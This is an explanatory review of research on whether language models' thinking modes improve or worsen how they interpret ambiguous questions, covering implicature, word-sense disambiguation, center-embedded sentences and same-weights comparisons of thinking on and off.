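# Does thinking before answering help or hurt a language model's reading of a question?

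## What is the intended reading of a question, and what does a thinking mode change?

"Is the library open on Monday?" can be a question about Mondays in general or about the coming Monday. If the coming Monday is a public holiday, these two readings have different answers, because the library is usually open on Mondays but will be closed that day. A librarian would guess from the situation which one the asker meant, but a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, has little more than the text it is given to go on.

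Many language models now have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. More thinking usually helps with mathematics and code, but it may not help a model interpret a question as the asker meant it, because a model can misread the question and still reason flawlessly from that misreading.

A reading is one interpretation of a sentence or question, and the intended reading is the one the asker had in mind. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call a question ambiguous when it allows several interpretations that lead to different answers. The difference in answers matters for testing. In an ordinary week, the answer to the library question is yes under both readings, so a model's yes doesn't show which one it took.

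### How a reading goes wrong

Sometimes a question is ambiguous because one word has several senses. An angler who asks which bank is best for a beginner means a stretch of river, so a reply about savings accounts would be based on the wrong sense. Sometimes the sentence structure is ambiguous even though every word is clear. Saparina and Lapata give the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Each reading produces a different database query and a different list of films.

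A model can also misread what a speaker leaves unsaid. An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it. For example, a teacher who reports that some students passed suggests that not all of them did, and a model that still thinks it likely that they all passed has missed this. An underspecified question leaves out information that the answer depends on. One of Saparina and Lapata's examples follows a passage about the successive rulers of Silesia, a region of Central Europe. The question "What other state ruled it?" comes after one about Bohemia and doesn't specify a century, and they list three defensible answers (Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire). The mistake is to give one of these as though it were the only answer, which they note language models often do.

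A hidden constraint is an unstated condition that a sensible answer must respect. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash two streets away, the short distance favours walking, but the car has to get there too. Finally, a model may substitute a familiar question for the one asked. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them at a time. If the prompt says the boat holds all three, one crossing is enough, and a reply that gives the traditional seven crossings answers the original puzzle instead. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) counts cases of a similar error, in which the prompt redefines a symbol and the model keeps using the standard meaning.

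The categories overlap, and the car wash example could also fit under missing information. But they all involve misreading the question, which is different from an ordinary mistake of reasoning. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) makes this distinction usefully when it sorts wrong answers to competition mathematics. A model that computes the area when the problem asks for the perimeter has failed at comprehension, while one that draws an invalid inference from the right concepts has failed at reasoning.

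### Who decides what the asker meant

The person who asks a question is the natural authority on its intended reading, but is almost never available. Most test items have no real asker, so researchers rely on the test's author or on human raters, whose judgments can be disputed.

*Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) recounts the linguist Craige Roberts's argument that the question under discussion settles whether "some" means "not all". The teacher's sentence "Some students passed" means that some failed if it answers "Did everyone pass?", but it need not mean that if it answers "Did anyone pass?" Printed on its own, the sentence has no settled intended reading, so a test author who marks one reading as correct is assuming a conversation that the test doesn't show.

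One difficulty with using raters is that they disagree. Saparina and Lapata treat different answers to the same item as a sign that it probably has several valid readings. In one dataset they use, the ambiguous questions have 2.21 accepted answers on average, most of which a majority vote would discard.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies "some" and "or", took most of its intended readings from the labels of existing datasets. For the paper's own scenarios, a blind author check matched the intended reading in all 24 cases. That is decent evidence that the scenarios are clear, though outside raters would have made it stronger. The paper also varied the framing. A model should include the implicature when asked what the speaker meant, but keep to what the words strictly state when asked whether the sentence is true. The intended reading therefore depends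 on the setting as well as the sentence, and a literal answer is an error only when the setting calls for the implicature.

### What happens when thinking is on

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a probability distribution from all the text so far, and the software picks the next token from that distribution. Thinking mode leaves this procedure alone and changes what the model writes first. In the notation of Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, *x* is the question, *r* the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while thinking) and *y* the final answer. The probability of a given trace and answer together is

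P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

The model first writes the trace *r*, token by token, based on the question, and then writes the answer based on both the question and the trace. With thinking off, *r* is empty and the answer depends on the question alone.

If the trace on the library question contains the sentence "the user probably means next Monday", every later token depends partly on that sentence. A trace can therefore bring up a reading that a direct answer would have skipped, or lead the model to abandon a correct one. Because tokens are chosen partly at random, two runs on the same question may also produce traces that settle on different readings.

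Turning thinking off often changes only the text that the model continues from. Much of the research uses Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba whose weights (also called parameters, the numbers set during training) anyone can download. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained a model to think, then trained it further on a mix of examples, some with a trace and some with an empty space where the trace would go. To turn thinking off, the template that formats the conversation writes an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) prints this template in full: a marker that opens the thinking block, a blank line, a marker that closes it, and then the answer. The model's weights stay the same, and it continues from a point where the thinking appears to be over.

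Some current models are still hybrids of this sort. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists a template setting for thinking in releases from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, and a similar parameter for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes three closed models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, as allowing thinking on or off with the same weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5 instead let the user pick an effort level, and Kou and colleagues compare the highest level with the lowest. Qwen3 also accepts a token budget. When the trace reaches the limit, the software cuts it off and inserts a sentence saying that the user's time is short, and the model answers from the reasoning it has so far. Kou and colleagues suspected that this sentence might itself influence the answer, so they also ran a version that adds only the closing marker.

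Chain-of-thought prompting is the older of two other things with names similar to "thinking mode". In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a handful of worked examples, typically eight, into the prompt with their intermediate steps written out, and the models imitated the pattern on new problems without any retraining. In two controls, the model either wrote a row of dots in place of the steps or gave its reasoning after the answer. Both times it did about as well as with no steps, so the benefit evidently came from what the steps contained and from their coming before the answer. These results apply to thinking modes only by analogy, because the 2022 models didn't have one.

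A thinking mode also differs from a pair of separately trained models, which share a name and a size but have different weights. In July 2025 the Qwen team released separate "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of its models, which Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called a reversal of the April design. According to Qwen's documentation, the Thinking versions work only in thinking mode and the Instruct versions only answer directly.

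### Reading the question and solving it

A right answer normally requires two things, taking the question as intended and then solving it. If a wrong reading never produces the right answer, the probabilities multiply:

P(right answer) = P(intended reading) × P(solving it, given that reading)

The product can be misleading. Suppose a model takes the intended reading of 70 questions in 100 with thinking off and solves 80% of those. With thinking on, it takes the intended reading of only 60 but solves 95% of them.

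| Invented numbers | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the intended reading | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Solves it, given that reading | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Right answer | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Right answer, if a wrong reading succeeds half the time | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rises by one point even though the share of intended readings falls by ten. That share could fall to about 0.59 before accuracy dropped, since 0.59 × 0.95 is roughly 0.56. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that thinking had helped slightly, and would miss that it had made the model worse at interpreting questions as intended.

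The formula assumes that a wrong reading always gives a wrong answer, which is not quite true. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of errors on logic puzzles, has a category called "fortuitous correctness" for steps in which a flawed premise happens to give a correct conclusion. Wei and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 50 correct answers by hand and found that two were correct by coincidence. Such coincidences are rare when the answer is an open-ended number, but they can be common on yes-or-no questions. The last row of the table shows the result when a wrong reading gives the right answer half the time. Thinking then appears to gain six points, despite the same ten-point loss in interpretation. Measuring the reading directly avoids this problem, for instance by asking the model which of two things the speaker meant.

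In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested setting up a school math problem separately from calculating the answer. In one problem, a woman earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They asked models for her pay, for the value of 12 × (50/60), or for the expression without its value, and another version replaced the numbers with letters. Across four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, chain-of-thought prompting helped far more with calculating than with setting up the problem. It raised average accuracy by 58.7 percentage points on the calculation, 17.6 on the expression with numbers, and 6.7 on the expression with letters. However, setting up a word problem is related to interpretation as meant here but not the same, since the problem's author tries hard to allow only one reading. These models are also two generations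 old.

### Why the same weights matter

If a thinking-only model misreads more questions than its instruct-only sibling, the cause may be the trace or the training that made it a thinking-only model, and comparing the two models cannot separate these causes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) has this problem. It compares reasoning and non-reasoning models of the same series on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. On one test, ToMATO, the non-reasoning model scored higher in every pairing. This result is useful for choosing between the two products, but it is weak evidence about the effect of thinking itself because the two kinds of model differ in many habits at once. For example, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found acknowledgements of uncertainty in 25–85% of responses from thinking models and 4–28% from their counterparts.

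In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) initially concluded from a comparison between models that reasoning makes them worse at handling conversations that call for emotional support. They retracted that conclusion after switching thinking on and off within each of 11 models. None got significantly worse with thinking on, and the pooled change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57.

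Chain-of-thought prompting has a different weakness. It keeps the weights fixed but changes the prompt, and the added words may themselves steer the interpretation. For example, a model shown eight worked sums may read the next item as a sum too. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) gives this as a reason for using the built-in mode, where the task prompt stays the same.

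That leaves the same-weights comparison, in which one model with unchanged parameters answers the same questions with thinking off and on. It gives the cleanest evidence available, provided that only the thinking changes. The Qwen team's own evaluations use a temperature of 0.6 with thinking, and 0.7 plus a penalty on repetition without it, so a test that copies those settings changes more than the thinking. Kou and colleagues kept the settings identical. For models that always think, they forced an empty thinking block, which probably puts such a model in a situation its training never covered.

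Training also limits what the comparison can show. Qwen3's developers drew the thinking examples for the fusion stage largely from mathematics, code, logic and science, and the direct-answer examples from a wider range that included translation and role-play. Switching on the thinking mode may therefore bring out habits learned from technical problems, as well as adding text before the answer. The comparison tests only thinking as a particular developer trained it.

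A model may still reason in its visible answer when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check for such reasoning in three Qwen3 models' answers to mathematics and science questions, and detected it in 92–100% of cases. The prompt in the paper's printed example asks for step-by-step reasoning, which must account for some of this, and a test that demands a bare "yes" or "no" leaves less room for it. Where models do reason with thinking off, the measured difference between off and on will understate the effect of reasoning.

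Because the same model answers every question twice, researchers can also compare the two answers to each question, which reveals changes that cancel out in the average. In Senthil Kumar's tests of whether Qwen3 models obey explicit instructions, thinking lowered the average pass rate by less than four points at every model size, yet between 10 and 20% of the prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

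## Where does thinking improve answers, and where does it make them worse?

Most studies of thinking modes score only the final answer, not how the model read the question, but their results are still a useful baseline. For example, if thinking makes little difference to answers on commonsense questions in general, finding no benefit on ambiguous ones is less surprising.

### Two results from 2024

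Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering from 110 papers. On average, chain-of-thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting a list of words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Across all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it. The researchers didn't count this difference as a real gain, since a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation.

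They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on many subjects, as much as 95% of the total improvement from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Chain-of-thought made little or no difference on WinoGrande, which is probably the closest of these tests to interpretation because the model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. It did help on CommitmentBank, one exception in the published results, which tests whether a speaker vouches for a claim inside a larger sentence.

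To find out why mathematics benefits, Sprague and colleagues had the model first write a plan, which for a math problem was a short Python program. They then compared three ways of getting an answer from it: the model answered immediately, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. On many datasets, most of the improvement came from working through the plan rather than from having one, and the interpreter usually did better still. The model interprets the problem mostly while writing the plan, so chain-of-thought prompting seems to help mainly after the problem has been interpreted. This agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found about setting up word problems.

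To find cases where thinking hurts, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when answering directly and 64.4% with chain-of-thought prompting, where guessing would get 50%. Seven of the eight models tested both ways did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, although some by only about two points. The paper also reports a 36.3-point drop for OpenAI's o1-preview, but that figure compares it with GPT-4o, a different model, because the researchers couldn't turn o1-preview's reasoning off.

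Chain-of-thought prompting also hurt all six vision models at recognizing faces, and it increased the rounds models needed to learn labels with exceptions by up to 331%. The other three tasks showed no consistent loss. For example, models generally got better at spotting logical contradictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models knowing formal logic that most human participants don't. So the tasks where deliberation hurts people only roughly predict where it hurts models. The three clear losses are also weak evidence about interpretation, because the instructions were plain and the models got worse at picking up patterns that are hard to describe in words.

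### How long should a model think?

Models that let users turn thinking on or off became common in 2025, and so did comparisons of the same model with and without thinking. Researchers have also studied how accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning trace. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with length at first and then falls.

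One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) credits to Wu and colleagues, is that every step carries some risk of error. If each step had a 1% risk and no errors were corrected, a 20-step trace would be free of errors 82% of the time, and a 100-step trace only 37% of the time. The paper itself proposes a different cause, the limited capacity of attention, which is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text.

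Length by itself is weak evidence that thinking causes mistakes, because harder questions produce both longer traces and more errors. The same review cites work by Yue Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought far more often. A model stuck on a hard problem would also write more and switch more often.

### Questions fixed and questions broken

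As in Senthil Kumar's tests, an average can hide changes in both directions. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two models, Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, on 6,828 multiple-choice questions about science and language, with thinking off and on. One question asks which figure of speech appears in the remark that nobody goes to a certain restaurant anymore because it's too crowded, and the answer is paradox. The approximate counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and the number of questions.

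| Outcome | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: wrong without thinking, right with it | 10.91% (about 745) | 20.45% (about 1,396) |
| Broken: right without thinking, wrong with it | 1.05% (about 72) | 7.50% (about 512) |
| Right both ways | 85.31% (about 5,825) | 62.60% (about 4,274) |
| Wrong both ways | 2.72% (about 186) | 9.45% (about 645) |

Hunyuan gained more from thinking than Qwen did (13.0 points against 9.9), but with thinking it also got wrong about 11% of the questions it had answered correctly without it, compared with only about 1% for Qwen. Some of these changes may be chance, and the paper reports no repeat runs in the same mode that would show how many.

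Zhao and colleagues sorted the broken answers into five groups by cause. In over-analysis and misinterpretation, the model dwells on a secondary detail and misses the main issue. In misapplication and overgeneralization, it applies a correct rule where the rule doesn't hold. In the third group, it relies on a false fact. In the fourth, it finds several interpretations or lines of reasoning but fails to settle on the most relevant one. In the fifth, the trace reaches the right conclusion, but the final answer doesn't match it.

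Over-analysis and indecision can both involve misreading the question. Misapplied rules and false facts are failures in solving it, and a final answer that contradicts the model's reasoning is an output error. Over-analysis and misapplied rules were prominent in both models, while Hunyuan also made more factual errors. These results are suggestive, but the categories don't cleanly separate misreading a question from failing to solve it. A model can understand a question and still fixate on the wrong detail, and the paper doesn't report whether independent raters agreed on the labels.

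The paper's main experiment put short statements in front of each question. With one misleading statement, such as a false definition of "paradox", the benefit of thinking for Qwen shrank from 9.9 points to between 3.0 and 3.7. With two, Hunyuan did 1.1 points worse with thinking than without. Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies misinformation. It's true that accuracy fell further from its starting point with thinking on, by 19.2 points against 11.5 for Qwen when there were two misleading statements. But Qwen still scored higher with thinking in every condition, so someone who expects bad context would have no reason to switch it off for that model. These errors also come from trusting a false statement more than from misunderstanding the question. (Longer reasoning amid distracting material is a related problem, which comes up later.)

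### Simple and fine-grained judgments

Judging a text's tone needs no calculation, so it is closer to interpretation than mathematics is. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) used three such tasks: calling a film review positive or negative, placing a product review on a five-step scale, and choosing one of 27 emotions for a social media post. In seven of the models, thinking could be turned on or off. The table shows how their F1 scores changed when thinking was on. F1 is out of 100 and penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones. The averages come from the paper's figures for each model.

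| Task | Models that improved, out of 7 | Range of changes | Average change | Average change with the best number of examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 5 | −0.9 to +2.1 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | 3 | −10.2 to +12.2 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Emotions, 27 labels | 6 | −6.1 to +16.0 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning harms simple tasks and helps complex ones. The evidence for a gain on emotions is strong, but the harm on simple tasks mostly disappears when the same model is compared with and without thinking. In that comparison, thinking barely changed the results on film reviews. The paper's largest loss, 19.9 points on film reviews, is the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which have different weights, and it disappears when the prompt includes examples. R1 scored 78 on this test while its smaller versions all scored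 above 92, so the loss may be due to something peculiar to that run. The benefit also doesn't grow steadily with the number of labels, since thinking did worse on product reviews than on film reviews.

The researchers' reading of the outputs suggests how thinking can worsen an easy judgment. When a review was clearly positive, the thinking models often brought up minor faults, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed the verdict as a result. Telling disappointment from sadness, by contrast, requires weighing small cues. Both tasks involve judging what a text conveys, but the instruction is unambiguous, so the study offers only indirect evidence about how thinking affects a model's reading of a question.

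### Palindromes

Thinking can make answers worse even when the task doesn't involve meaning. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a string of letters reads the same forward and backward. It used 800 strings, half of them palindromes, and included zero, one or four solved examples in the prompt. It always took each model's most probable next token, which largely rules out chance differences between runs.

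With no examples, thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 0.919 to 0.955. With one example it lowered accuracy from 0.899 to 0.819, and with four from 0.952 to 0.886. With four examples, the paper reports an odds ratio of 27.5 between thinking making correct answers wrong and correcting wrong ones. Together with the accuracies, this implies that thinking made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected 2. Almost all the lost accuracy was on real palindromes, of which the model recognized about 91% without thinking and 77% with it. It made almost no mistakes on the other strings in either mode.

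Larni and colleagues suggest that the traces add variation in surface format. This fits poorly with their own data, because the software could read every answer and nearly all the new errors went in the same direction. The solved examples, which show answers without reasoning, may instead disrupt the trace, since thinking helped when there were no examples. Either way, the model is failing to carry out a simple check, not misreading the question.

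Gemma4-31B showed essentially no difference between modes on this task or on three others where it already scored highly, such as counting letters. Given four examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored 100% on counting letters with thinking and 98% without. So the palindrome result doesn't show that thinking harms work with letters in general. Larni and colleagues also caution that turning thinking on or off changes the chat template and the maximum output length as well as the trace.

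### What thinking models do in their traces

Thinking models' responses are longer and also differ in the behaviors they contain. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* used GPT-4o to label which of nine behaviors appeared in each of 15,282 responses from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The thinking models voiced uncertainty more often than their counterparts. They also corrected themselves in about 21–55% of responses, against 3–15% for their counterparts, and considered alternative hypotheses in 22–52%, against 4–18%. Planning was about equally common in both groups on mathematics and general knowledge. Most of these comparisons are between separately trained models rather than models with the same weights.

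To see whether a behavior goes with correct answers, the paper computes what it calls lift:

lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent)

A model may voice doubt mainly on hard questions and get those wrong anyway, so a simple average over all questions would be misleading. The paper therefore also compared responses to the same problem, using eight responses to each of 250 competition mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B. In the thinking version, responses that contained a self-correction were 27 points more accurate than those that didn't. Responses that raised alternative hypotheses were 5 points more accurate, while voicing uncertainty made a difference of about 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the version without thinking, responses that voiced uncertainty were 9 points less accurate.

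The strongest association was with well-calibrated confidence, meaning that the model sounds as sure as its reasoning warrants. The association was 31 points in the thinking version and 52 in the other. But GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it judged confidence, so it may have marked confidence as appropriate partly because the answer was right. The paper reports that GPT-4o seldom gave this label to correct answers with faulty reasoning, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

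Self-correction matters most after a mistake. The paper's recovery rate is the share of responses with at least one detected failure, such as an invalid inference, that still end in a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Recovery, thinking models | Recovery, counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | Puzzles in images | 23.0% | 8.4% |
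| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many fields | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU | Specialist questions with images | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reading comprehension | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered more than twice as often as models without thinking on three benchmarks and about equally often on two. On LogiQA2, the models without thinking recovered more often and were more accurate overall (58.4% against 54.1%), even though they skipped more steps. The paper attributes this to LogiQA2 rewarding quick recognition of an argument's form. That may be right, but the explanation came after the results. Recovery is also a loose measure, because lucky guesses count as failures but are correct by definition, so some apparent recoveries are coincidence.

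### Results closer to interpretation

The same paper contains a rare count of misreadings. GPT-4o labeled 18.0% of responses from the thinking version of Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 as misreading the given text. Prompting the model to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right framework and notice missing information lowered this to 11.8%, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. Prompting for doubt at every step raised misreadings to 20.0% and cut accuracy to 80.2%. The model was thinking in all three conditions, so these results can't show whether thinking itself causes misreadings. They suggest that misreadings are common even in mathematics, and that the way a model thinks affects how often they happen.

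*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helped on questions about social intent, where a literal reading leads to the wrong answer. It hurt on some questions about physical intuition and on trick questions about scope, the part of a sentence that a word such as "not" or "only" applies to. The paper attributes this to thinking giving a model the chance to reconsider an overly literal first reading, but also to abandon a correct one. This is plausible, but it would fit almost any mixed result, because whenever thinking changes an answer, it replaces either a wrong first answer or a right one.

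Some failures look like misinterpretation but happen after the model has understood the request. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that coordinates searches and other tools. With thinking on, it sometimes failed in execution by trying to do a calculation in its trace instead of running code, or by assuming a document was unavailable without trying to open it. In other cases, it rewrote a neutral search query to confirm a guess it had already made about part of the problem. This is closer to changing the question, although the model changed only what it searched for.

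*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* provides somewhat better evidence that long deliberation can do harm in questions about what people believe. Wrong answers tended to have longer traces, which could reflect harder questions, but capping the number of thinking tokens also reduced the problem. The paper attributes the harm to ambiguity, which led models into wide-ranging searches and self-corrections that made their answers worse. It also found that models often started from the answer options and tried to justify one of them. Making the model reason to a conclusion before matching it to the options counteracted this. Some of the apparent harm from thinking may therefore come from the multiple-choice format, which could also affect any test of interpretation that gives the model a fixed list of readings.

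## Does thinking help a model pick the right word sense or sentence structure?

Word sense disambiguation means choosing, from a list of dictionary senses, the one a word has in a particular sentence. For the angler's question about the best bank, a system should pick the riverside over the institution. The list often comes from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English that draws very fine distinctions between senses. A fixed list makes answers easy to score, but it also makes the task easier for the model, which only has to recognize the right sense.

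The best current models have little room to improve at picking the right word sense. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, compared 57 models on 4,861 words in context, and the leading ones scored around 95%. They report that accuracy trades off against reasoning effort and cost, so extra thinking apparently improves accuracy, but it can't add much to scores this high.

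Some of the answers still counted as errors may not be wrong. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 items on which models' answers differed from the official label, and they agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One item was "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The official label for "study" was the act of investigating, but all three reviewers chose the written document. The sentence that follows the item mentions "the report", which supports their choice.

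### Working out one word

Take the sentence "After the match, the bat was placed carefully back into the player's bag." One dictionary used in this research lists 12 noun senses of "bat", including the flying mammal and the sports equipment. A reasoning trace could use several cues to choose between them:

- **Grammar:** "bat" follows "the" and is the subject of "was", so it's a noun. This rules out the verb "to bat" but doesn't separate the animal from the equipment.
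- **Neighboring words:** "match", "player" and "bag" all point to the equipment.
- **Topic:** the sentence is about putting things away after a game, which again fits the equipment.

A model that answers directly has to combine these cues before it writes its first word. Models can often do this, and a later section covers how they represent senses internally. Writing the cues out doesn't guarantee the right answer. In "A bat flew out of the player's bag after the match", the same three neighbors still suggest sport, but "flew" makes the animal far more likely.

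Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2024) made an early attempt to use such cues in *Can LLMs assist with Ambiguity?* One of their prompts asked for a separate answer from each of the three cues and then took a majority vote. They tested it only on items the models had previously got wrong, and it corrected 57 of 234 for GPT-3.5 and 54 of 191 for GPT-4. The test therefore couldn't show how many correct answers the prompt would have made wrong.

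### Training small models to explain their choice

The same team later trained small models to write such reasoning themselves. In *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026), they trained eight models, each with at most about 4 billion parameters, on FEWS, a collection of about 101,000 sentences with many uncommon word senses.

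They added two kinds of written rationale to the data. For the first, a program picked the five words closest in meaning to the target word from up to ten words on each side of it, and the rationale was a chain of reasoning from those five words to a sense. For the second, a larger model that already knew the correct sense explained why it fitted and why the others didn't. There were only about 10,000 rationales of the second kind.

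Training on the neighbor rationales raised Qwen3-4B's F1 score from 61 to 74 and Gemma-3-4B's from 54 to 75. Training on the second kind of rationale brought the scores to 72 and 68 with a tenth of the data. Three of the smaller models never learned to reason as intended.

These gains can't be attributed to the rationales, because the starting scores come from models with no training on the task, and any training on 101,000 labeled sentences might have helped. The researchers did train models without rationales, but those models had to write a definition instead of picking one from a list, and were scored on how similar it was to the official one. On that measure, Qwen3-4B improved from 75.3 to 80.4 and Gemma-3-4B fell from 75.3 to 74.6, apparently because its definitions were wordier. A fair comparison would have trained models with and without rationales to choose from the same list.

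The results on difficult items are more informative. The table gives F1 scores for the models trained on neighbor rationales and for the strongest other system in each of the paper's comparisons.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Strongest other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses with few training examples | 76.5 | 75.7 | 90.7 (GlossGPT) |
| Senses absent from training | 72.7 | 71.9 | 79.5 (GlossGPT) |
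| Rare and specialist senses | 78.5 | 64.4 | 77.1 (SANDWiCH) |
| Items that earlier systems missed | 54.2 | 40.7 | 53.4 (SANDWiCH) |
| Misleading adjective added | 84.7 | 81.2 | 90.7 (T5-xl) |
| Context contradicts the expected sense | 85.2 | 81.1 | 71.8 (FLAN-T5-xl) |

Both small models lost only about 4 points on senses they had never seen in training, while GlossGPT, which prompts one of OpenAI's GPT models, lost 11. One would expect this if the small models had learned how to compare a sentence with definitions rather than just facts about particular words. They also did well when the whole context contradicted the usual sense. But a single misleading adjective hurt their performance more than that of T5-xl, an older model, as one might expect from a method that starts from nearby words.

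Verbs were harder than nouns, so Sumanathilaka and colleagues tried adding grammar to the rationales, such as a verb's tense, subject and object. This worked slightly better than rationales about meaning alone, but neither version beat the simple neighbor analysis. Combining everything was worst, with Qwen3-4B scoring 60.2, against 67.9 with neighbors only. The researchers suggest that the models treated the extra material as noise. The small number of grammar rationales, about 4,500, may also be part of the reason.

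### The same models with and without an explanation

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of writing out reasoning in *WiC is Not WSD*, where they gave six open models the same items with and without an instruction to explain before answering. This tests chain-of-thought prompting, not a thinking mode. Two of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and may have reasoned without being asked.

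In one task, the model chose a word's sense from a list of broad senses. In the other, called Word-in-Context, it judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers ran this task with both broad and fine sense distinctions, and with and without showing the model the list of senses.

| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a broad sense | 86.3% | 92.7% |
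| Same meaning? Broad senses, list shown | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Same meaning? Broad senses, no list | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| Same meaning? Fine senses, list shown | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Same meaning? Fine senses, no list | 67.7% | 66.8% |

More than half of the average gain in choosing a broad sense came from one weak model, Mistral-7B, whose accuracy rose from 68.8% to 89.2%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved only from 96.6% to 97.0%. An explanation therefore helped most with models whose direct answers were poor. The test covered 20 words and left out idioms and metaphors (the next section covers figurative language).

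Zhou and colleagues suggest that explaining leads models to exaggerate fine distinctions between word senses. In their example, "club" refers once to a social or sporting club and once to a decision-making body. Human annotators give both the same meaning, an organized group, while a model may call them different meanings.

Some of the paper's data suggests the opposite. On broad senses with the list shown, models recognized 62.8% of the same-meaning pairs without an explanation and 73.8% with one, so explaining made them less inclined to split senses. Human reviewers did find that many of the models' errors came from overly fine distinctions, but every response they reviewed included an explanation, so the review can't show whether explaining caused those errors. The reviewers also sided with the model in 76 of the 140 supposed errors they checked on the fine task, which makes the labels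 too uncertain for a half-point drop to mean much.

### Who did what to whom

Sentence structure can also make the intended reading hard to find, even when it is the only grammatical one. In a center-embedded sentence, one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "the dog the cat chased ran", which means that the cat chased the dog and the dog ran. In "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over.

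Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 9,720 questions about 360 such sentences, which had one to six embedded clauses. Half of the sentences described plausible events. In the other half, the researchers gave each noun a verb that suited a different noun, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail."

The implausible sentences test parsing better than the plausible ones. If a sentence says that a dog chased a cat, a model can answer "Who chased the cat?" from what it knows about dogs and cats. In the waiter sentence, that knowledge of the world suggests that the mailman delivered the mail, and only the grammar shows that the waiter did. A model that guesses from world knowledge should therefore do much worse on implausible sentences, while one that parses should do about equally well on both. The comparison is imperfect because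 many implausible sentences contain awkward multiword verbs, such as "lane-split past", which make it harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins.

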